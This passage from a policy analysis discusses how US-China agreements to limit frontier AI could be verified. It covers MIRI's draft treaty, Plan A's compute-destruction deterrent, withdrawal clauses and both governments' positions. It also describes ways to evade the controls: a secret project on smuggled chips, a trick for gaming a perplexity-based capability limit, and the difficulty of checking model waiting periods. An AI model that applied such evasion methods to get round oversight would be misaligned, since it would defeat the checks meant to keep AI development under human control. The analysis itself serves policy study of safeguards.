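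The missing 1.5 percent is still a lot of computing power. It would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly 100 days if they were all H100s working together. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. Kokotajlo also argues that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the public ones, but this argument works only while the public projects keep advancing. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, a secret project would have a fixed target to overtake, and Gan's model suggests that overtaking gets easier as chips accumulate.

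The two plans take opposite approaches to research. Plan A would make companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot unsafe methods and other companies could catch up. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic warned that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for sharing such work. Another commenter argued that secrecy is also risky, because if only the two governments knew about such an algorithm, each could use it without the other noticing.

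Plan A would deter cheating through *mutually assured compute destruction*. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Each country could cripple the other's AI industry but would lose its own in return. In the earlier deterrence condition, the loss from getting caught is then enormous, so even a modest chance of detection could deter cheating. A false alarm would also be extremely damaging.

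Kokotajlo wants the destruction to include every data center built after the deal, because the race would otherwise restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Forethought points out that how much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Extra chips could hardly make things worse if an uncontrolled race was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, but they could raise the risk a lot if it was 10 percent.

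The plan puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training above 10²³, and research that advances toward superintelligence | AI capability, under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Members | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible; others get no AI chips | The United States and China first, then every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain |
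| Checks | Chip tracking, monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100s, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers | Chip tracking, monitored data centers, publication of AI research |
| Response to a violation | Talks and sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of the violator's computing power, at the cost of one's own |
| Ending | When experts agree that alignment methods work and other safeguards are in place, perhaps after decades | Superintelligence in 2040, or later if alignment takes longer |

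### Objections and replies

Plan A explains at length how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but says very little about how they would settle a dispute before doing so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with an episode from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress toward AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The essay contrasts this with the WTO, whose procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. It also notes that experts might never agree on whether a dangerous AI advance had begun, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

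One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government that lets its rival switch off its data centers would want to know exactly when the rival may do it.

The essay also objects that Plan A's monitoring would make it easy for governments to read almost anything people ask an AI system. It reports that the plan would let only 100,000 H100-class chips worldwide, about one in a million, serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their data. Up to 100 billion would run without that guarantee. The plan's author replied that it would still work with far more private use and without its ban on new open-weight models. The author also expects worse surveillance under most of the alternatives, because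 fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. A commenter countered that the governments carrying out the plan could agree to drop its privacy rules.

MIRI responds to similar concerns by arguing that the current race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. It suggests limiting the new powers with narrow legal authority, multilateral controls and transparency. How persuasive this is depends heavily on how soon one expects superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

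A halt would also delay useful technology. MIRI acknowledges this, along with the costs to industry and the loss of the American lead. Its draft would let people go on using existing models and would exempt specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Plan A gives up less, according to its own forecasts. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33, and governments then cap growth at one doubling a year. The claim that the slowdown would sacrifice so little depends on these extraordinary figures. Astral Codex Ten argues for a delay of decades at most, partly because a longer one would leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI might help prevent.

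Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so the limits could be wrong from the start. MIRI set them low for this reason and would allow later changes, but either country could veto a change. The draft also assumes that the halt begins before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control inference too, which MIRI considers more invasive. Developers have had another year to improve their models since MIRI published the draft, so an agreement might now need some of those controls. Plan A's moving ceiling avoids a fixed compute limit, but officials in both countries would have to agree on how capable each new model is.

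### Proposals from inside the AI companies

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. To check that pace directly, a foreign inspector would have to measure how much of a company's research was done by AI systems. A limit on research compute would be easier to verify. Kokotajlo, for example, suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to confirm that no more than 20,000 were being used for research. They would still need to distinguish an AI agent working for the company's researchers from one working for a customer.

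Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

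A US law along these lines wouldn't bind companies in China, so China would need a similar law, and each government would want evidence that the other was enforcing its own. Foreign inspectors could read the risk assessments and interview the evaluators. The waiting period would be much harder to check. Inspectors could record a hash of the new model's weights on the day training ended, but they would also have to establish that no copy was used for research during the next 60 days, which would be difficult because running a copy might take only a few chips.

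On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI capability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the measure.

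Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower score means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a minimum score. Inspectors could calculate it without writing dangerous test questions, but they would need the model's probabilities and a text that the company hadn't seen.

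On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as software engineering, as it did for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a perplexity limit could miss the improvement entirely.

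Gaming the measure could be simple. A company could add a step that halves every probability the model gives to real text and assigns the other half to meaningless strings. The perplexity in the example would rise from 4 to 8, making the model look weaker, and removing the step would restore the original model.

Even honestly reported scores can be misleading, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, but one divides them into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7. Negotiators could fix this by measuring prediction per character. The other problems are more serious and make perplexity a poor basis for an agreement between rivals unless inspectors also test what the models can do and examine the software around them.

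### Ending an agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier arms control and environmental treaties end. None of them defines the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. They mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Conditions for lifting the limits would be difficult to write for AI. For example, governments might lift them once nobody could get a model to produce harmful output. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days after its developers opened the test to the public. If the condition were an absence of AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but it would not show whether the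 danger had passed, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that leaves these conditions for later. During those five years, a new organization would propose conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. If the member governments couldn't agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

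The default when governments disagree may matter more than the number of years. The limits in Finke's proposal eventually lapse unless the members agree on conditions, so a government that wants to race can reject every proposal and wait. MIRI's draft keeps the limits unless both countries agree to change them, which lets a government that benefits from the halt prolong it after the danger has passed. MIRI's default is safer if the danger is real and lasting, but it gives a dissatisfied government more reason to withdraw.

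Finke would let a country withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far has taken about that long, so if a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties' notice periods. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

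Withdrawal clauses have a mixed history. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defenses. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't recognize the withdrawal.

In a two-country agreement, formal notice of withdrawal would give the departing country little advantage, because the other could give its own notice the next day and be free of the limits one day after the first country. But inspectors and monitoring equipment would have to stay in place throughout the four-month notice period, or the first country could start training early.

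A government that planned to race in secret would have no reason to give notice of withdrawal. A government can also stop cooperating without withdrawing, as Russia did with New START. An AI agreement would therefore need a rule for suspensions, such as one that frees the other side from the limits if a government keeps inspectors out for 30 days. Thirty days is less than a third of the 100 days that 290,000 chips would need to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Plan A, the other side could also withhold the messages that keep the chips running.

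## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept outside checks

All of these plans require both governments to let outsiders check on them. Neither the United States nor China appears to have said publicly whether it would admit the other's inspectors to its data centers. But statements by officials in both countries about AI rules, chips and each other suggest that both governments would refuse for now.

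### The American position

Trump opposes strict rules on AI but not every safeguard. In Shenzhen on 19 November he said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", though he added that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that earlier that month he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. A worldwide inspection body looks like the kind of global regulation he rejects. He might accept a deal with China alone if it clearly burdened both countries equally.

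Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks, has been more open. Before the September round, he said the United States was willing to discuss "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo 2026, in *Scoop*). In his 10 November speech, covered by *The Straits Times*, he said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" and expected risk management to move into new areas as AI advanced. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. His remarks leave room for verification later, but none of the measures he listed would involve an inspection.

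The US government already restricts foreign access to some models. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export control order covering two of them, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July, according to Brookings, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A mutual audit that gave Chinese examiners access to a restricted model would probably need an exemption.

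### The Chinese position

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more readily than Trump does. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington said both sides should "check brakes before setting off". The newsletter aisafetychina took this as a sign that China would discuss a wide range of safety issues (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

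China's government also wants the United Nations at the center of AI governance. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) counts three Chinese plans for global AI governance or capacity-building between 2023 and 2025, and contrasts them with American wariness of multilateral forums. The paper grants that China's engagement may be more show than substance, but argues that it wins China support in developing countries. Supporting the UN commits China to very little inspection, since no UN body has the power to inspect a data center.

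Xi uses the word "reciprocity" for the US–China relationship as a whole, while Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a center for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, applies it specifically to AI. She supports exchanging incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews or compliance systems "defined unilaterally by the US". She doesn't speak for the government, though her condition resembles what China obtained in the 2022 agreement on accounting inspections. The terms of that agreement were formally reciprocal, and Chinese officials were present at the inspections.

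Cai Cuihong's condition would rule out the American testing framework as the common standard, because Chinese experts had no part in writing it. American companies would object similarly to a Chinese standard. Wong and Fedasiuk point to a safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry. The benchmark includes a category for "sensitive politics" such as territorial sovereignty. An acceptable standard would have to leave out such matters and cover only dangers that both governments recognize.

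### Chips outside the talks

The US trade representative ruled out discussing chip export controls when the two sides met in September. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened them. The department now requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would end up in China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The new rule also restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

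China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway, but the dispute could still end the dialogue. The first AI session took place under the two countries' trade consultations, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China also suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over an unrelated dispute, American arms sales to Taiwan.

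Export controls also make China less likely to accept inspections, because a full declaration of its chips would expose smuggled ones. That would be true even if the talks left export controls out. China would probably want a promise that inspectors' reports could not be used to enforce the controls, and the US government would find that hard to give while it was tightening them.

### A lead of a few months

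American companies still have the most capable models, but their lead is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, which probably matters more to the two militaries. Both estimates compare downloadable models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between the countries. They also leave out unreleased models.

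Trump thinks rules could make the United States lose its lead in AI. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly said the country that leads in AI "wins". The US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China replies that the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

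These views make it difficult to choose a limit. If the two countries agreed to stop at the capability of today's best American model, Chinese developers could keep going until they matched it, and the American lead would be gone. That might take three months at their current pace, or somewhat longer if they rely on American ideas. If each country instead stopped where it was, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Plan A's shared ceiling would also erase the American lead, so only a president much less attached to that lead than Trump would propose it.

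In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress, including by keeping its chip controls. China's foreign ministry responded by criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The reaction is understandable, because Amodei was asking China for restraint while proposing to keep it behind.

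A short American lead in AI could make an agreement more attractive to the United States. If China is only a few months behind, it would soon catch up if the United States paused alone, so the United States would need Chinese restraint sooner. But inspectors would have less time to find a secret Chinese program before it overtook the United States.

### Fear of spying

Both governments have reason to worry that inspectors would gather intelligence as well as evidence of compliance. Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that AI safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read such statements, and an inspection would reveal far more than talks.

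According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers are right when they argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, but people in Washington can easily take this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's program for using the model to find and fix software flaws had 150 member organizations by July, none of them Chinese. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by Brookings, calls giving China access to the latest American models "politically radioactive".

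The subject became more sensitive in November, when The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. Huang had resigned by the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Whether or not the allegation is true, an American politician who proposed letting Chinese engineers into a data center would now have to answer questions about it.

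Managed access and one-way links would limit what an inspector could learn, but they can't remove the suspicion that the inspector is an intelligence officer.

### No office that can both test and decide

Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may hold back cooperation sooner than distrust does. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power over companies or other agencies, and the agencies with power know much less about testing.

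| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing expertise | The Commerce Department's civilian testing center; the Energy Department for nuclear risks; the NSA for cyber capabilities | Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Power over companies | Federal testing is voluntary | The Cyberspace Administration of China must clear generative AI services for the public |
| Leadership of the talks | Bessent's Treasury Department | Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade negotiations |

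The civilian testing center has the most experience testing frontier models for a range of risks, but it can't stop a release and is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024, and Asia Society thinks this kind of weapons risk could be one of the easier subjects for technical exchange. The NSA has much more influence than either, but it also conducts cyber operations, which makes it awkward to include in early talks with China.

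China's foreign ministry represents the country in AI diplomacy but lacks the technical staff and rank to direct the agencies involved. The commerce ministry has more leverage through trade policy, but higher-ranking bodies can overrule it. If the commerce ministry's negotiators agreed to let inspectors count chips, the military and the security services would still have to open any sites they controlled. Brookings mentions a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits above the internet regulator. He could get agencies to cooperate, but he would need experts with him to judge what he was agreeing to.

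American negotiators would have a similar problem with private companies. The Treasury Department can't order a data center to admit Chinese inspectors. Congress would probably have to pass a law, as it did in 1998 for chemical weapons inspections, and some of its members are working on tighter limits on technology sales to China.

Asia Society is right that the leaders' approval is not enough, since the 2024 channel had that and still lapsed. But creating the missing offices seems easier than building trust. Trump and Xi could each name a lead agency and give it power over the others, and the talks might push them to do it. Asia Society expects that even a modest arrangement, with technical channels under political oversight and a few confidence-building measures, would take at least one to two years.

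### Rival blocs

The United States, India and eight other members of Pax Silica, the US partnership on AI supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity in November. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavor, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that they would also coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the newspaper called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.

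China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Two of its members, Brazil and Indonesia, are among the five countries in the new American chip rule, so the US–China rivalry is already drawing in other governments.

This division matters for verification because neither country makes AI chips alone. Inspectors tracking new chips from the factory would need help from the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking equipment. A group like Pax Silica could organize that help, and would be a sensible place to start if the aim were only to check China. But China would be unlikely to trust a chip register kept by a group it accuses of blockading it. Joint American and Chinese records, or a neutral registrar, would take longer to set up but would be much more likely to satisfy both countries.

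### Binding limits or risk reduction

Americans who favor talking to China about AI disagree about what the talks are for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to aim for safety agreements that would hold back Chinese AI development somewhat and put "modest constraints" on American models too. In a Brookings piece that quotes him, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue against this. They think technical experts should meet regularly to share ways of testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that damage critical infrastructure. These meetings would not be a negotiation, and neither government would do anything in exchange for what the other did.

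The need for outside checks depends largely on which side of the dispute one takes. The Brookings approach, which draws on Sheehan's idea of parallel safety work, mostly avoids them. Pursuing McGuire's aim would lead toward inspections, because each government would want to know whether the other had kept its promise.

MacCarthy and Schonander are more realistic about what the two governments would agree to this year. They worry that bargaining would turn a technical exchange into a contest over advantage. For example, they would not offer China more powerful chips in exchange for limits on its open models. Nor would they use the talks to press China to stop publishing its models, since China would see that as an attack on its industry. However, their approach, unlike McGuire's, can't stop a dangerous training run that each government would halt only if the other did. McGuire's approach can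 do so, at least in principle, if the two sides can find limits worth accepting and ways to check them.

He wants the United States to tighten export controls to keep the largest possible lead, and argues that this would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". That may be true of exchanging test methods, but it is harder to believe of limits on development, because China would have to accept constraints and foreign checks while the United States worked to widen the gap. The United States would need to offer something else in return, most obviously limits on its own most advanced models.

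Triolo's proposal falls between the two. The governments would set up a mechanism for managing crises and define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Brookings considers even this too ambitious for the next phase, but would allow red lines and limits on releases once the two sides had built some trust. Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing, since people who expect dangerous models within a year or two are much less willing to wait for trust to build.

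### Small steps with support on both sides

Chinese scholars' proposals are mostly closer to Brookings than to McGuire. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects where the risks are clearly shared. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would go further on nuclear weapons. He wants Britain, France and Russia to join the 2024 statement on human control, and he wants China and the United States to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command because he doesn't think a total ban is realistic. Cai Cuihong would limit cooperation to high-risk issues so that security doesn't become a reason to restrict ordinary AI and scientific exchange. She also wants developing countries to have a say. In aisafetychina's summaries, none of these proposals includes inspecting data centers.

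There is still a fair amount of overlap:

| Step | Who supports it | What a government would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods for testing models | Bessent, Brookings, Xiao, Cai Cuihong | Its methods, but not its models |
| Report serious AI incidents | Both governments, Xiao, Cai Cuihong; Brookings suggests a similar commitment | Only the incidents it chooses to report |
| Agree on terms and a short list of risks | Brookings, Xiao | Its view of the main dangers |

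McGuire wants more than this, but his support for cooperation on safety suggests that he would accept these steps as a start. Xiao also proposes joint or parallel exercises in which officials practice responding to an AI incident. An exercise would quickly show whether each government had someone who could answer an alert and get other agencies to act on it.

Exchanging test methods could lead to a first, very limited outside check. American and Chinese laboratories would run the same harmless test on a downloadable Chinese model and compare their scores. Neither side would have to open its data centers or reveal secrets.
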